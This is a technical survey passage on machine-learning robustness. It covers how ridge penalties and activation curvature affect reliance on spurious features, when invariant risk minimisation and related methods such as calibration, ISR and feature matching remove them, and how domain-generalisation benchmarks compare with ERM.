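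The Schur complement in the example is v(1 − α²), and C peaks when τ equals the square root of this quantity. As α approaches 1, the peak moves towards τ = 0, so a smaller penalty is enough to cause reliance. With v = 1 and a perfect correlation, even a tiny penalty gives C ≈ ½, because the two features are then interchangeable in training and dividing the weight equally between them minimises the penalty.

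The link between scale and reliance also suggests compressing the environment feature as a remedy. *Implicit Feature Reweighting for Label-Free Graph Generalization* proves, for a ridge model with two features, that this compression reduces the environment feature's influence on the prediction and restores part of the lost core weight. Discarding low-variance directions altogether can have the opposite effect. In *Optimal Representation Size*, Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues (2026) analyse regression on only the strongest principal directions and find that part of the signal in the dropped directions "leaks" onto the retained ones that correlate with them.

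### The trade-off with test loss

People usually choose λ by the loss on held-out data from the training distribution. Bombari and Mondelli prove that the λ that minimises this loss lies in an interval where C is still increasing with λ. People who choose λ this way therefore accept some reliance on the spurious features in return for a lower in-distribution loss.

C also gives a lower bound on the loss after the correlation disappears. Suppose that in a new environment the core and spurious features keep their own distributions but are independent of each other. The spurious part of the output, ⟨w_s, x_s⟩, then only adds noise to the prediction, so its variance adds to the loss. A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so this variance is at least C²/Var(y), and

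out-of-distribution loss ≥ noise variance + C²/Var(y)

The bound can be far below the actual loss, because C captures only one kind of error. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (Patil, Du and Tibshirani, 2024) derives the limiting loss of ridge regression on a new distribution when there are many examples and many features. The table applies this formula to the example with α = 0.9, a noise variance of 1 and ten examples per feature.

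| Penalty λ | C | Loss, correlation 0.9 | Loss, correlation 0 | Loss, correlation −0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.11 | 1.58 | 2.06 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 1.10 | 1.48 | 1.86 |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 1.08 | 1.29 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.19 | 1.50 | 1.81 |

The unpenalised model has C = 0 but the highest loss of the four after the correlation vanishes or reverses. Its weights are right on average but noisy. In training, the difference between a core feature and its partner has a variance of only 0.2, compared with 3.8 for their sum, so the data provide little information about the weight on that difference. Errors in this weight add little to the loss while the two features move together, but much more once they stop doing so. C does not detect these errors because it measures the spurious weights along a single direction, where the errors of many coordinates average out.

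In this example, λ = 0.1 is the best penalty in all three columns because the true weights fall equally on the sums and the differences. Patil and colleagues prove that when the true weights are random and have no preferred direction, the best penalty does not depend on the new distribution of the inputs. This penalty equals the number of features per example times the noise variance, divided by the squared length of the true weights. If the labels contained no noise, the best penalty here would be zero, and any reliance that a penalty created would add error without any benefit.

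In general, the best penalty depends on the shift. When Patil and colleagues removed the digits 2, 3 and 4 from an MNIST test set, the best penalty fell from 1.03 to −0.48. A negative penalty rewards larger weights. But they prove that the best penalty is never negative when there are fewer features than examples and the rule linking inputs to labels stays the same. A rising C is therefore not enough reason to drop the penalty.

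The trade-off also requires enough data. In the example with unit noise, C is still rising at the best penalty only if there are more than about 2.8 examples per feature. With two examples per feature, the best penalty is 0.5, which is past the peak in C, so a stronger penalty would lower C and raise the in-distribution loss.

### A penalty that nobody set

The same analysis applies to a large non-linear model called a random features model. It multiplies the input by a fixed random matrix, applies an activation function to each result and trains only the weights on the outputs. Bombari and Mondelli prove that when this model is heavily overparameterised, its C matches that of linear ridge regression with a positive penalty, even if the random features model is trained with λ = 0.

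The penalty comes from the curved part of the activation function. Write the activation as a linear part plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with its input:

activation(t) = μ₁t + remainder(t)

With very many random features, the remainders of one example form a long vector that is almost perpendicular to the remainders of every other example, so they work like the noise features in the model of Sagawa and colleagues. If the linear part of the model leaves a residual r_i on example i, fitting that residual with the remainders adds an amount proportional to r_i² to the squared norm of the weights. The smallest weights that fit all the data therefore minimise the sum of squared residuals plus a multiple of the squared linear weights, which is the ridge objective.

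If the random matrix is scaled so that t has variance 1, the implied penalty is

λ_implied = (input features / examples) × (variance of the remainder / μ₁²)

For the activation function tanh, the linear part has a variance of 0.367 and the remainder 0.027, so the second factor is 0.075. With α = 0.9 and two examples per input feature, λ_implied is 0.037, τ is 0.062 and C is 0.16. An activation whose remainder has 1% of the variance of its linear part would give a C of 0.04. Bombari and Mondelli compare tanh with a nearly linear activation of this kind. Both models have enough parameters to fit every training example, so the comparison separates the effect of curvature from that of model size.

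The implied penalty shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so more data reduces this kind of reliance as long as the model stays overparameterised. The result also requires the true relation to be linear. If the label depended nonlinearly on the core features, the remainders could fit part of that dependence as well as noise.

Bombari and Mondelli support the theory with experiments on Gaussian data, coloured MNIST digits and CIFAR-10. The image experiments matter because pixels are not Gaussian and labels such as "boat" are not linear functions of them. Colour is a simple feature in their sense because tinting a whole digit changes many pixels together, which puts a lot of variance into very few directions, whereas the variance from a digit's shape is spread over many.

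### A conflicting claim about ridge

*Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) states the opposite proposition, that a ridge penalty never increases the absolute weight on a shortcut feature. Its model is also linear, and the shortcut features have no effect of their own on the target.

The two-feature example contradicts this, since a penalty raises the spurious weight from 0 to as much as 0.31. The proof sketch by Hong and colleagues correctly shows that ridge shrinks the weight on each principal direction of the data, but a principal direction usually mixes several features. In the example, the directions are the sum and the difference of the core and spurious features. Without a penalty, both directions have the same weight, and their contributions to the spurious feature's weight cancel. At τ = 0.44, the penalty shrinks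 the weight on the sum by 19% and the weight on the difference by 81%, so the contributions no longer cancel and the spurious feature gets a positive weight.

They are also right to warn that a penalty weakens both shortcuts and causal features when nobody has labelled the causal ones. In the example, the core weight has halved by the time C peaks. They add that a lasso penalty, which penalises the absolute size of the weights, can move all the weight to the shortcut when the shortcut correlates perfectly with a causal feature.

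### When a stronger penalty reduces reliance

The benefits that Sagawa and colleagues found come from a different setting, with a background generated from the label and a reweighted loss. Without reweighting, the effect of a penalty follows from the earlier formula for the relative spurious weight under squared loss. Adding a ridge penalty to the normal equations gives

w_s / w_c = mean(θ) m_s (σ_c² + λ) / [ m_c (σ_s² + Var(θ) m_s² + λ) ]

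The ridge penalty acts like extra noise of equal size in both features. As it grows, the relative weight tends to mean(θ)m_s/m_c, the value after the first step of gradient descent. Whether the weight rises or falls depends on which feature is noisier.

Suppose both means are 1. With a noiseless background, a noisy shape (σ_c = 1) and 90% of animals in the majority groups, a penalty of λ = 1 lowers the relative weight from 2.22 to 1.18, but even a larger penalty cannot bring it below 0.8. With an almost perfect shape (σ_c = 0.1), a noisy background (σ_s = 1) and θ fixed at 1, the same penalty raises the relative weight from 0.01 to 0.50. The regression of Bombari and Mondelli resembles this second case because its core features have no measurement noise.

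Reweighting makes the groups equally large in the loss, so mean(θ) is zero and the relative weight is zero for every λ. A penalty then cannot create reliance. It can still stop a large model from memorising the minority examples, which would explain why it helped the reweighted models of Sagawa and colleagues much more than it helped models trained with ordinary ERM.

A penalty also helps when the misleading directions are the quiet ones. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, study *linear probes*, which are regressions that predict some quantity from the internal activations of a neural network. They call a direction spurious if it correlates with the quantity in the sample but changing it does not change the network's output as it should. Along a principal direction with sample variance s, the ridge weight is

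weight = (covariance with the target) / (s + λ/n)

In a sample of n points, a direction with variance s that is unrelated to the target still has a small covariance with it by chance, typically √s × σ_f/√n, where σ_f is the target's standard deviation. Without a penalty, the direction's weight is this covariance divided by s, or about σ_f/√(sn), which grows without limit as s shrinks. An unpenalised probe can therefore put most of its weight on directions in which the activations hardly vary.

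The researchers tested this on Llama-2-7B, an open language model, with 8,000 prompts about people born in the twentieth century. A probe predicted each person's year of birth, and the researchers then replaced one person's value along the probe's direction with a second person's. If the network used that direction, the decade it predicted should have changed to the second person's.

| Direction | Error in predicting the birth year | Error after the swap |
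|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised probe | 0.067 | 13.7 |
| Ridge probe | 0.251 | 7.1 |
| Direction trained on the swaps themselves | 0.689 | 6.4 |

The unpenalised probe had the lowest prediction error on the data used to fit it, but swapping along its direction did no better than leaving the network unchanged. Increasing the penalty improved the results of swapping up to a point and then made them worse.

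This is consistent with the result of Bombari and Mondelli. In both cases, the penalty moves weight from low-variance directions to high-variance ones, so it reduces reliance on the spurious directions if their variance is low and increases it if their variance is high.

### Removing the preference for large variance

One way to address the preference for high-variance directions is to rescale the data before fitting. *Whitening* centres the data and transforms them so that every direction has variance 1 and no two are correlated. Holstege and colleagues show that, in whitened coordinates, the original ridge penalty and the squared norm that the max-margin classifier minimises both include a term v_j²/s_j for a weight v_j along a direction with original variance s_j. The same weight therefore adds a larger penalty along a low-variance direction. Fitting to whitened data makes the penalty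 equal for all directions.

They analyse the Gaussian model with groups and noise features, with equal noise variance σ² in the core feature and the unscaled spurious feature. The spurious feature is then multiplied by a factor that can be as large as one likes. With more noise features than examples, the max-margin classifier on whitened data has a spurious contribution, relative to the core contribution, of

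ρσ² / (1 + σ² − ρ²)

where ρ = 2p − 1 is the average correlation in training. The scale factor has dropped out. What is left is the relative weight that unpenalised squared loss would give with unlimited data, even though this classifier fits every training example.

Whitening removes reliance caused by scale but not by noise. With p = 0.9, the ratio is only 0.02 for σ = 0.1, the value Holstege and colleagues use in their simulations, but 0.59 for σ = 1. Whitening also needs a good estimate of the covariance matrix. When the numbers of noise features and examples are nearly equal, plain whitening greatly inflates some uninformative directions, so Holstege and colleagues use an estimator that adjusts the eigenvalues.

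On features from a pretrained image network, whitening raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 percentage points. Scaling each coordinate separately did not help there, because it leaves the correlations between coordinates in place. On MultiNLI, where a classifier judges whether one sentence follows from another and negation words are the spurious attribute, whitening made no significant difference. Whitening helps only to the extent that the spurious features are also the simple, high-variance ones, and negation probably was not high-variance, since the classifier did shift to lower-variance directions.

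### Penalties in larger models

The size of the model can reverse the effect of a penalty. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) analyses ridge regression on random linear projections of data from two Gaussian groups. It compares the gap in loss between the groups when they share one model with the gap when each has its own. In simulations with balanced groups and no spurious correlation, weakening the penalty generally widened the shared model's relative gap when the model had more parameters than examples, and narrowed it when the model had fewer. With a very strong penalty, the two gaps were about equal. The paper measures unequal losses rather than the use of a particular feature, so its measure can change differently from C.

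For deep networks, the closest equivalent of a ridge penalty is *weight decay*, which shrinks the weights slightly at every training step. *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026) varied it on CIFAR-10 photographs with an added shortcut of strength 0.95. Networks with weak decay kept relying on the shortcut. With intermediate decay, the size of the weights peaked and then fell, and accuracy on clean images reached about 58%, the highest in the sweep. Strong decay kept the weights small from the start and prevented learning.

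With weight decay fixed at an intermediate value, clean accuracy was 78.2% for a shortcut of strength 0.5 and 10.2% for a perfect shortcut, which is chance level for ten classes. Weight decay could favour the real features only when the training data contained some exceptions to the shortcut.

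## What training on several environments can remove

A learner that knows which environment each example came from could minimise the highest loss over the training environments instead of the average loss that ERM minimises. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under standard conditions, the solution is a stationary point of some weighted average of the environments' losses. This approach therefore resembles ERM with different shares of data from each environment, and if θ is positive in every environment, no choice of shares removes the spurious weight.

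### The IRM objective

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) as an alternative. It looks for features on which the same classifier is best in every training environment. The predictor has two parts: a function Φ that computes features from the input, and a classifier w that predicts the label from those features. If R_e is the average loss in environment e, the objective is

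minimise Σ_e R_e(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w

subject to: in every training environment e, no other classifier on Φ has a lower loss than w

With unit means and noise, the best weight for body shape is 2 in every environment, so body shape satisfies the constraint. Greenness violates it if θ is 1 in one environment and 0.5 in another, because its best weight is then 2 in the first and 1 in the second. Features that contain no information also satisfy the constraint, which is why the objective includes the loss.

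The problem is hard to solve because each constraint contains its own optimisation problem, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraints with a penalty. The squared distance between w and the best classifier for each environment would be a poor penalty because it can be very large when the features are almost ideal. In their regression example, X₁ causes the target and the target causes X₂. If the features are X₁ and cX₂, the best coefficient on cX₂ is 0.91/c when σ² = 10. The distance therefore grows without limit as c approaches zero, but it is zero at c = 0, where the features are ideal.

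They use the slope of the loss instead, which is zero at a minimum. In the practical version, called IRMv1, Φ computes the whole score and w is a single number fixed at 1:

minimise Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ × (slope of R_e(w × Φ) in w, at w = 1)² ]

A larger λ puts more emphasis on invariance.

### How many environments IRM needs

Rosenfeld and colleagues determine when IRM succeeds in the Gaussian model. Let d_s be the number of spurious dimensions and E the number of training environments, each with unlimited data. The learner sees a linear mixture of the core and spurious features. Their Theorem 5.1 has two parts:

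- If E > d_s, then under certain non-degeneracy conditions, any linear features that satisfy the constraint with a non-zero classifier exclude the spurious features. The optimum is the core-only classifier.
- If E ≤ d_s and the spurious means are linearly independent, some linear features satisfy the constraint, include spurious ones and give a lower training loss than the core-only classifier. The optimum therefore uses spurious features.

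The second part depends on finding a direction p of length 1 in which the spurious features look stable. In environment e, the feature ⟨p, x_s⟩ has mean y⟨p, μ_e⟩ and variance σ_e², so its best weight is 2⟨p, μ_e⟩/σ_e². This weight is the same everywhere if

⟨p, μ_e⟩ = σ_e² μ̃ for every training environment

for some number μ̃. There are E equations and d_s unknowns, so a solution exists when the means are linearly independent. Adding this feature to the core features lowers the loss because it carries information about the label.

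An earlier condition from Arjovsky and colleagues requires about d − r + d/r environments for an input with d dimensions and r learned features. With 10 core dimensions, 90 spurious dimensions and 10 learned features, that is 100 environments, compared with 91 in the newer theorem. The earlier result also did not cover cases with fewer environments.

### Two countries and two background features

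In the smallest example, the background has two features, grass and cloud. Cows are linked to grass in the first country and to cloud in the second, so the spurious means are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The core mean is 1, and all noise has standard deviation 1.

The best classifier in the first country is 2x_c + 2x_grass, and in the second it is 2x_c + 2x_cloud. Neither background feature satisfies the IRM constraint on its own. But (x_grass + x_cloud)/√2 has mean 0.707y and variance 1 in both countries, so its best weight is 1.41 in both. Adding it to the shape gives

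score = 2x_c + x_grass + x_cloud

This classifier is the linear classifier that ERM learns. The two background features are interchangeable in the pooled data, so ERM gives them equal weights, and among classifiers that do so, this one is the best in each country. No linear classifier has a lower training loss, and this one satisfies IRM's constraint, so it is also the IRM optimum.

In both countries, y × score has mean 3 and standard deviation √6, so the error is Q(1.22) = 0.110, compared with 0.159 for the core-only classifier. In a new country with spurious mean (−1, −1), the mean of y × score is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 and the error is 0.5. Some variants of IRM penalise differences in loss between environments, but the two losses are equal here, so the penalty does not rule out this classifier.

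A third training country with mean (1, 1) rules out the sum x_grass + x_cloud, because the sum has mean 2y and variance 2 there, so its best weight is 2 instead of 1. Any other direction (a, b) would have the same best weight in all three countries only if a = b = a + b, which requires both to be zero. IRM then returns the core-only classifier. ERM with squared loss would still give each background feature 0.6 times the core weight, and its error in the country with mean (−1, −1) would be 0.56. The third country does not have to contain a reversed correlation, but its mean must lie off the line through the first two means, so a country with mean (0.5, 0.5) would not help.

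In the common model, where μ_e = θ_e μ_s, all the spurious means lie along one direction, so two environments with different θ and the same noise are enough, however many dimensions the background has. The larger requirement applies when the background features linked to the label differ between environments.

One of the non-degeneracy conditions cannot hold when E = d_s + 1. The conclusion still follows if every environment has the same noise, as above, but it can fail otherwise. For example, it fails when the core feature has mean 1 and variance 1 in both environments, and a single background feature has mean 1 and variance 1 in the first environment but mean 2 and variance 3 in the second. The best weight on x_c + 0.414x_s is then 2.41 in both environments, so a classifier using this combination satisfies the constraint, and it has a lower error than the core-only classifier in both. The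 proof therefore needs at least d_s + 2 environments when noise levels differ.

### Below the threshold

IRM can fall short of the threshold without doing much harm. Suppose there are E countries, each with its own background feature of mean 1, so d_s = E. By the same symmetry, ERM and IRM give the same solution, with a core weight of 2 and a weight of 2/E on each background feature. The table shows the error in training and in a new country whose spurious mean also has length 1 but points opposite to the classifier's background weights.

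| Countries | Training error | Error in the new country |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.110 | 0.405 |
| 10 | 0.147 | 0.257 |
| 100 | 0.157 | 0.185 |

A classifier that uses only the core features has an error of 0.159 throughout. With 100 countries, IRM still uses the background, but a shift no larger than the differences seen in training raises its error only to 0.185. Its error is 0.5 if all 100 background features reverse at full strength, but that shift is ten times as long.

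The threshold in simulations roughly matched the theorem. With six spurious dimensions, Rosenfeld and colleagues found that IRM failed about as badly as ERM under a reversal until it had more than six environments, though it occasionally succeeded with exactly six. Training was unstable, and it often collapsed to the ERM solution unless they tuned λ and the learning rate carefully.

Aubin and colleagues found a similar result on a Gaussian problem with five spurious dimensions. With three environments, IRMv1 had an error of 48–49%, no better than ERM, although a classifier that ignored the spurious features had almost no error. With about six environments, IRMv1 came close to that classifier. On their cows-and-camels problem, where the shape features are tiny, ERM did slightly better than IRMv1.

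### Classifiers that use only the background

The constraint can also accept a classifier that ignores shape altogether. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove in Theorem 5.3 that when E ≤ d_s and the spurious means are linearly independent, such a classifier exists. It has a lower error than the core-only classifier in every training environment where

σ_e μ̃ > ‖μ_c‖/σ_c

and the classes are not too unbalanced. The left side measures how well the stable-looking direction separates the classes, and the right side does the same for the core feature.

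In the example with two countries, the left side is 0.707 and the right side is 1. Using the background alone gives an error of 0.240, so shape is better. If the means are (2, 0) and (0, 2) instead, the left side rises to 1.41 and the error from using the background alone falls to 0.079. That same background rule has an error of 0.998 in a country with mean (−2, −2).

With perpendicular means of equal length m and unit noise, the left side of the condition is m/√E, so each extra environment weakens the background classifier. In simulations by Rosenfeld and colleagues, the condition still held until the number of environments was on the order of d_s minus the number of core dimensions.

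### Non-linear features

Adding environments helps in the linear case because each one removes a possible direction. This counting argument fails for a non-linear Φ, which can behave differently in different regions of the input. Rosenfeld and colleagues show this by constructing a predictor that ignores the background on almost all the training data and uses it elsewhere.

In their simplified theorem, all spurious noise has variance 1. Draw a ball around the spurious mean of each class in each training environment, with squared radius εd_s for some ε above 1. Inside the balls, Φ outputs only the core features. Outside them, it outputs the core and spurious features together. The classifier on top uses the ERM weights. Their Theorem 6.1 then establishes three properties:

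1. The IRM penalty is at most of order p² (c d_s + the average of ‖μ_e‖²), where c depends only on ε and p = exp(−d_s × min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²)/8).
2. The predictor matches the core-only classifier on at least a fraction 1 − p of the training distribution, and ERM on the rest.
3. In a new environment whose spurious mean is far enough from all the training means and their opposites, it matches ERM on nearly every example.

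With 1,000 spurious dimensions and ε = 1.5, p is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. No realistic training set would contain an example outside the balls, so ordinary training data would not reveal the problem.

The new environment does not have to be extreme for its examples to fall outside the ball. If its mean is at distance D from a training mean, its examples lie at a squared distance of about D² + d_s from the training mean. They fall outside the ball once D² exceeds (ε − 1)d_s, which here means once D exceeds about 22. (The theorem requires more than 39 to make the proof work.) If every coordinate of every mean were drawn from a standard normal distribution, two means would typically be about 45 apart, which is far enough.

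Reversing one training environment does not by itself cause this failure, because cows then appear where that environment's camels used to be. That region lies inside a ball, where the predictor ignores the background. The very large errors that Rosenfeld and colleagues derive from their reversal bound require a mean that is both reversed and far from the training data.

The theorem proves that such a predictor exists, but not that gradient descent finds it, and a real network may well learn something smoother. Still, its existence means that a low IRM loss does not guarantee invariance, and that any guarantee for non-linear features needs some assumption about which functions the network learns.

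### What the penalty leaves out

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) found in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that IRMv1 can fail even on simple problems. For standard losses, the original IRM constraint requires the expected label given the features to be the same in every environment, but IRMv1 checks only whether rescaling the score would reduce the loss.

Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, explain the failure. Under squared loss, the slope is zero in environment e when

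average of score² = average of y × score

Both sides can change with the environment, so the condition can hold everywhere while the relationship between score and label changes.

In a small example from the Gaussian model, both features have mean 1, the core feature has variance 1.5 and the spurious one 0.5, and the two training environments have θ = 1 and θ = 0. With weights (1/3, 1/3), both sides of the condition are 2/3 in the first environment and 1/3 in the second. The classifier therefore satisfies the IRMv1 condition with squared loss, even though there are more environments than spurious dimensions. Its average loss is 0.5, compared with 0.6 for the best core-only predictor, so it does better on IRMv1's own objective. At θ = −1, the classifier's error is one half.

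The original constraint rejects the score, because 95% of examples with a score of 0.5 are cows in the first environment and 82% are in the second. The scalar condition with logistic loss also rejects it, because the log-odds are linear in a Gaussian score and the best multiplier differs between the environments. The first part of Theorem 5.1 assumes this kind of data. Huh and Baidya note that IRMv1 fails in more general linear problems with non-Gaussian noise.

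A method called MRI requires the average of y × score to be equal in all environments. In the example, this average is w_c + θw_s, so the condition forces w_s to be zero. With more than d_s environments in general position, MRI provably removes every spurious dimension from a linear predictor. The proof does not assume Gaussian noise, but it does assume that the relationship from label to core features, which is the direction MRI checks, is the same in every environment.

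On a version of Coloured MNIST where shape predicts the label correctly 90% of the time and colour's correlation with the label reverses at test time, Huh and Baidya report a test loss of 0.73 for ERM, 0.29 for MRI and 0.24 for a reference predictor without the spurious feature. IRMv1 with the usual penalty had a loss of 0.69 in both training and testing, the same as a classifier that gives each label a 50% probability for every image. A more careful optimisation method reduced its test loss to 0.47. IRMv1's poor record therefore comes partly from the optimiser and partly from the condition itself.

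More environments do not help if the spurious feature predicts the label perfectly in all of them. Deng and Jia (2022), in *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, give an example in which the spurious feature is ±1 in one training environment and ±0.5 in the other, always with the same sign as the label. A classifier that uses only this feature makes no errors in either environment, so it is optimal in both under 0-1 loss, but it misclassifies every example when the sign reverses. Gaussian noise rules out this case because the classes always overlap, but a finite sample with many spurious dimensions can still be perfectly separable.

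Yoshida and Slavakis (2025) prove in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* that if the training losses add up to at most δ, the squared slope used in the penalty is at most 2Lδ in each environment, where L limits how fast the slope can change. A large network that reaches a very low loss by using the background therefore also gets a very low penalty. This is one reason invariance penalties lose their effect in models that interpolate. They argue that the problem is most likely when the training environments are similar, since the same shortcut then works in all of them.

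Their remedy squares the slope for each example before averaging, so that positive and negative slopes cannot cancel, and exaggerates the differences between environments. For example, with two environments, one possible setting makes the new penalty twice the larger environment penalty minus the smaller. They report better accuracy than earlier IRM variants on synthetic data and four image datasets. But under squared loss, the slope for an example is zero when the model fits it exactly, so this penalty is also zero when the model fits every training example exactly. It can help only while some training examples still have an appreciable loss.

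### Calibration in every environment

A classifier is *calibrated* if its probabilities match the actual frequencies. For example, of the animals it gives a 90% chance of being a cow, 90% are cows. Wald and colleagues propose requiring calibration separately in every environment in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*. If a 90% prediction of illness is right 85% of the time in one hospital and 95% in another, the classifier probably uses something that differs between hospitals.

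In the Gaussian model, let M_e and S_e be the mean and standard deviation of y × score. The true log-odds given the score are 2M_e/S_e² times the score, so a classifier that treats its score as log-odds is calibrated when

2M_e = S_e²

The score 2x_c + x_grass + x_cloud satisfies this in both original countries, where M_e = 3 and S_e² = 6. Data from either the country with mean (1, 1) or the one with mean (−1, −1) would show that the classifier is miscalibrated. In the first, M_e is 4, and a prediction of 90% is right 95% of the time. In the second, M_e is 0, and every prediction is right half of the time.

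Wald and colleagues prove that if a linear classifier is calibrated in more than 2d_s training environments in general position, its weights on the spurious features are zero. This threshold is about twice IRM's, but the theorem allows the whole covariance of the spurious features to change between environments. With one spurious dimension, two environments can be too few, because the earlier feature x_c + 0.414x_s, multiplied by 2.41, is calibrated in both.

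A second theorem covers regression when the distribution of the causes also changes between environments. If there are d_c causal features and more than max(d_c + 2, d_s) environments, a calibrated model must have the true coefficients on the causes and zero coefficients on the spurious effects, again under non-degeneracy conditions. The analogous case in classification is one where animal shapes vary from country to country but a given shape always means the same animal.

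Calibration does not ensure accuracy, since a classifier that always predicts the overall share of cows is calibrated when that share is constant. Wald and colleagues therefore combine calibration with an ordinary loss. They also use calibration to choose between trained models and to correct a model's probabilities after training. Their method found the invariant classifier in a problem that Kamath and colleagues had used to criticise IRMv1.

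### Methods that need fewer environments

IRM uses the environments only to compare the best classifier in each one. If the core features have the same distribution within each class in every environment, a learner can compare the features directly across environments.

*Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) gives two methods for removing spurious directions. The first, ISR-Mean, averages the features of the cows in each environment. The core part of these averages is constant, so they differ only in spurious directions. ISR-Mean discards the directions in which the averages vary and runs ERM on the rest. In the three-country example, the averages are (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1). Their differences span the grass and cloud directions, so only shape is left. This takes d_s + 1 environments, as IRM does with equal noise,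 but needs no difficult optimisation.

The second method, ISR-Cov, compares the covariance matrices of two environments. If the variance of the spurious noise differs between the environments and the variance of the core noise does not, the matrices differ only in spurious directions. Two environments are then enough for any d_s. The method would fail in the three-country example, where all noise has the same variance. Both methods require the user to choose how many directions to keep.

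*Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang and Balasubramaniam, 2023) extends ISR-Mean to more than two classes. With k classes and d_s spurious dimensions, the extended method needs about d_s/k + 1 environments, so ten classes and 100 spurious dimensions require 11 environments instead of 101.

*Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) replaces the assumption of equal noise in every spurious direction with a weaker one, that each environment's spurious covariance is an arbitrary matrix plus a random one. In each round, the algorithm takes new environments and keeps the largest set of directions whose covariances match across them. Core directions always match, while spurious directions that match by chance in one round are unlikely to match again in the next. Each round removes at least about half of the remaining spurious dimensions, so 1,024 dimensions take about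 ten rounds, and the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of d_s, apart from smaller factors.

IRM still fails with the random covariances. Chen and colleagues prove that with at most d_s environments and linearly independent means, some purely spurious feature has the same best classifier in all of them. They also prove that if the core mean has length 1 and all noise has a standard deviation of at least 1, any linear classifier with more than 97.7% accuracy in every training environment must get more than half of its average score from the spurious features. Its error is therefore at least one half when the means of those features reverse.

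Chen and colleagues reject a simpler algorithm that would need only a constant number of environments in their model, because it depends too much on the model's details. The same criticism applies to ISR-Cov, which needs fewer environments because it assumes more about what stays constant. If the core noise also varied, for example because one country's cameras were worse, comparing covariances could discard shape along with the background. In the regression example of Arjovsky and colleagues, the variance of the cause changes between environments, so a method that matches covariances would discard it.

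### Adjusting only the last layer

These methods start from given features, whereas a network has to learn them. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, argue that ordinary training already learns them well enough. In their experiment, the features from ERM were adequate for new environments, but the linear classifier on top of them was not. They conclude that retraining only that classifier with a little data from the new environment would give excellent performance.

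In the Gaussian example, data from the new environment can make invariance unnecessary. In the country with mean (−1, −1), the best weights are (2, −2, −2), which give an error of 0.042, compared with 0.159 for the core-only classifier.

For cases without such data, Rosenfeld and colleagues propose transforming the features of each training environment into a shared form and fitting one linear predictor to them. The objective is convex, so training avoids the local minima of IRM. The method matched or outperformed earlier methods on features from fine-tuned networks.

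Wang and colleagues provided further evidence by refitting only the last layer of trained networks with ISR. They treated each value of the spurious attribute as an environment. The table gives worst-group accuracies for networks trained by ERM.

| Data | Original last layer | ISR-Mean | ISR-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62.9% | 76.1% | 82.5% |
| CelebA | 46.4% | 55.4% | 79.7% |
| MultiNLI | 66.0% | 72.6% | 74.2% |

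The networks had evidently learned much more about the core features than their original last layers used. The gains came with little loss of average accuracy, except for ISR-Cov on CelebA, where it fell from 95.1% to 90.1%. The gains were much smaller, and sometimes absent, for networks already trained with group DRO. Only two environments were available, far fewer than the dimensions of a network's features, so the theorem for ISR-Mean applies only if the background acts mainly along one direction.

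ISR can work with few environment labels. On Waterbirds, ISR-Mean reached a worst-group accuracy of 73.4% with labels for a random 10% of the training images. Which version of ISR works better depends on the features. On features from a pretrained CLIP model, ISR-Mean raised worst-group accuracy from 53.0% to 71.8%, while ISR-Cov raised it only to 55.8%.

### Fewer demands on the new environment

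The thresholds for IRM and calibration protect against any spurious mean, however large. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, require only that the learner find a classifier with an error of at most τ in nearly every new environment. They assume that training and test environments are drawn at random from the same distribution, and that some classifier in the learner's set has an error of at most τ − α in all of them.

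The number of environments this takes depends on what Dwork and colleagues call the *domain shattering dimension*. A set of environments is shattered if, for every way of dividing it in two, some classifier has an error below τ − α on one part and above τ on the other. The dimension is the size of the largest such set. They prove upper and lower bounds on the required number of environments that match up to logarithmic factors. The learner reaches the upper bound by minimising the highest error over the training environments, the approach that Arjovsky and colleagues had rejected.

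In the common Gaussian model, this dimension is at most 2, regardless of the number of features. A linear classifier's error only rises or only falls with θ, so no classifier can have low error at two values of θ and high error at one between them, and three environments can never be shattered. In general, the dimension is at most of order d log(1/α), where d is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a set of classifiers is. For linear classifiers, d is about the number of features, and in the worst case the number of environments again grows roughly in proportion to it.

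The two kinds of guarantee can favour different classifiers. If every new country resembles one of the first two in the example, the score 2x_c + x_grass + x_cloud keeps its error of 0.110, and removing the background would raise it to 0.159. Suppose instead that a country with mean (−1, −1) is possible but so rare that the training sample is unlikely to include one. The same classifier still meets the goal of Dwork and colleagues with τ = 0.12, although it would be no better than guessing in that country.

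## Whether benchmarks show the predicted failure

On many benchmarks, methods that remove unstable features do no better than ERM in new environments, though they should do better if ERM relies on those features. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built DomainBed, a suite of seven datasets with several environments each, and used it to compare nine training algorithms under the same conditions. Carefully implemented ERM performed as well as the best methods on all seven datasets. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports that, in a second large benchmark, IRM and one other method did not improve on ERM on any dataset. The paper contrasts this with the strong results of such methods on Coloured MNIST, where researchers added the spurious correlation themselves. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in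 *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, describe benchmark results as a challenge to the promise that causal modelling leads to robust generalisation.

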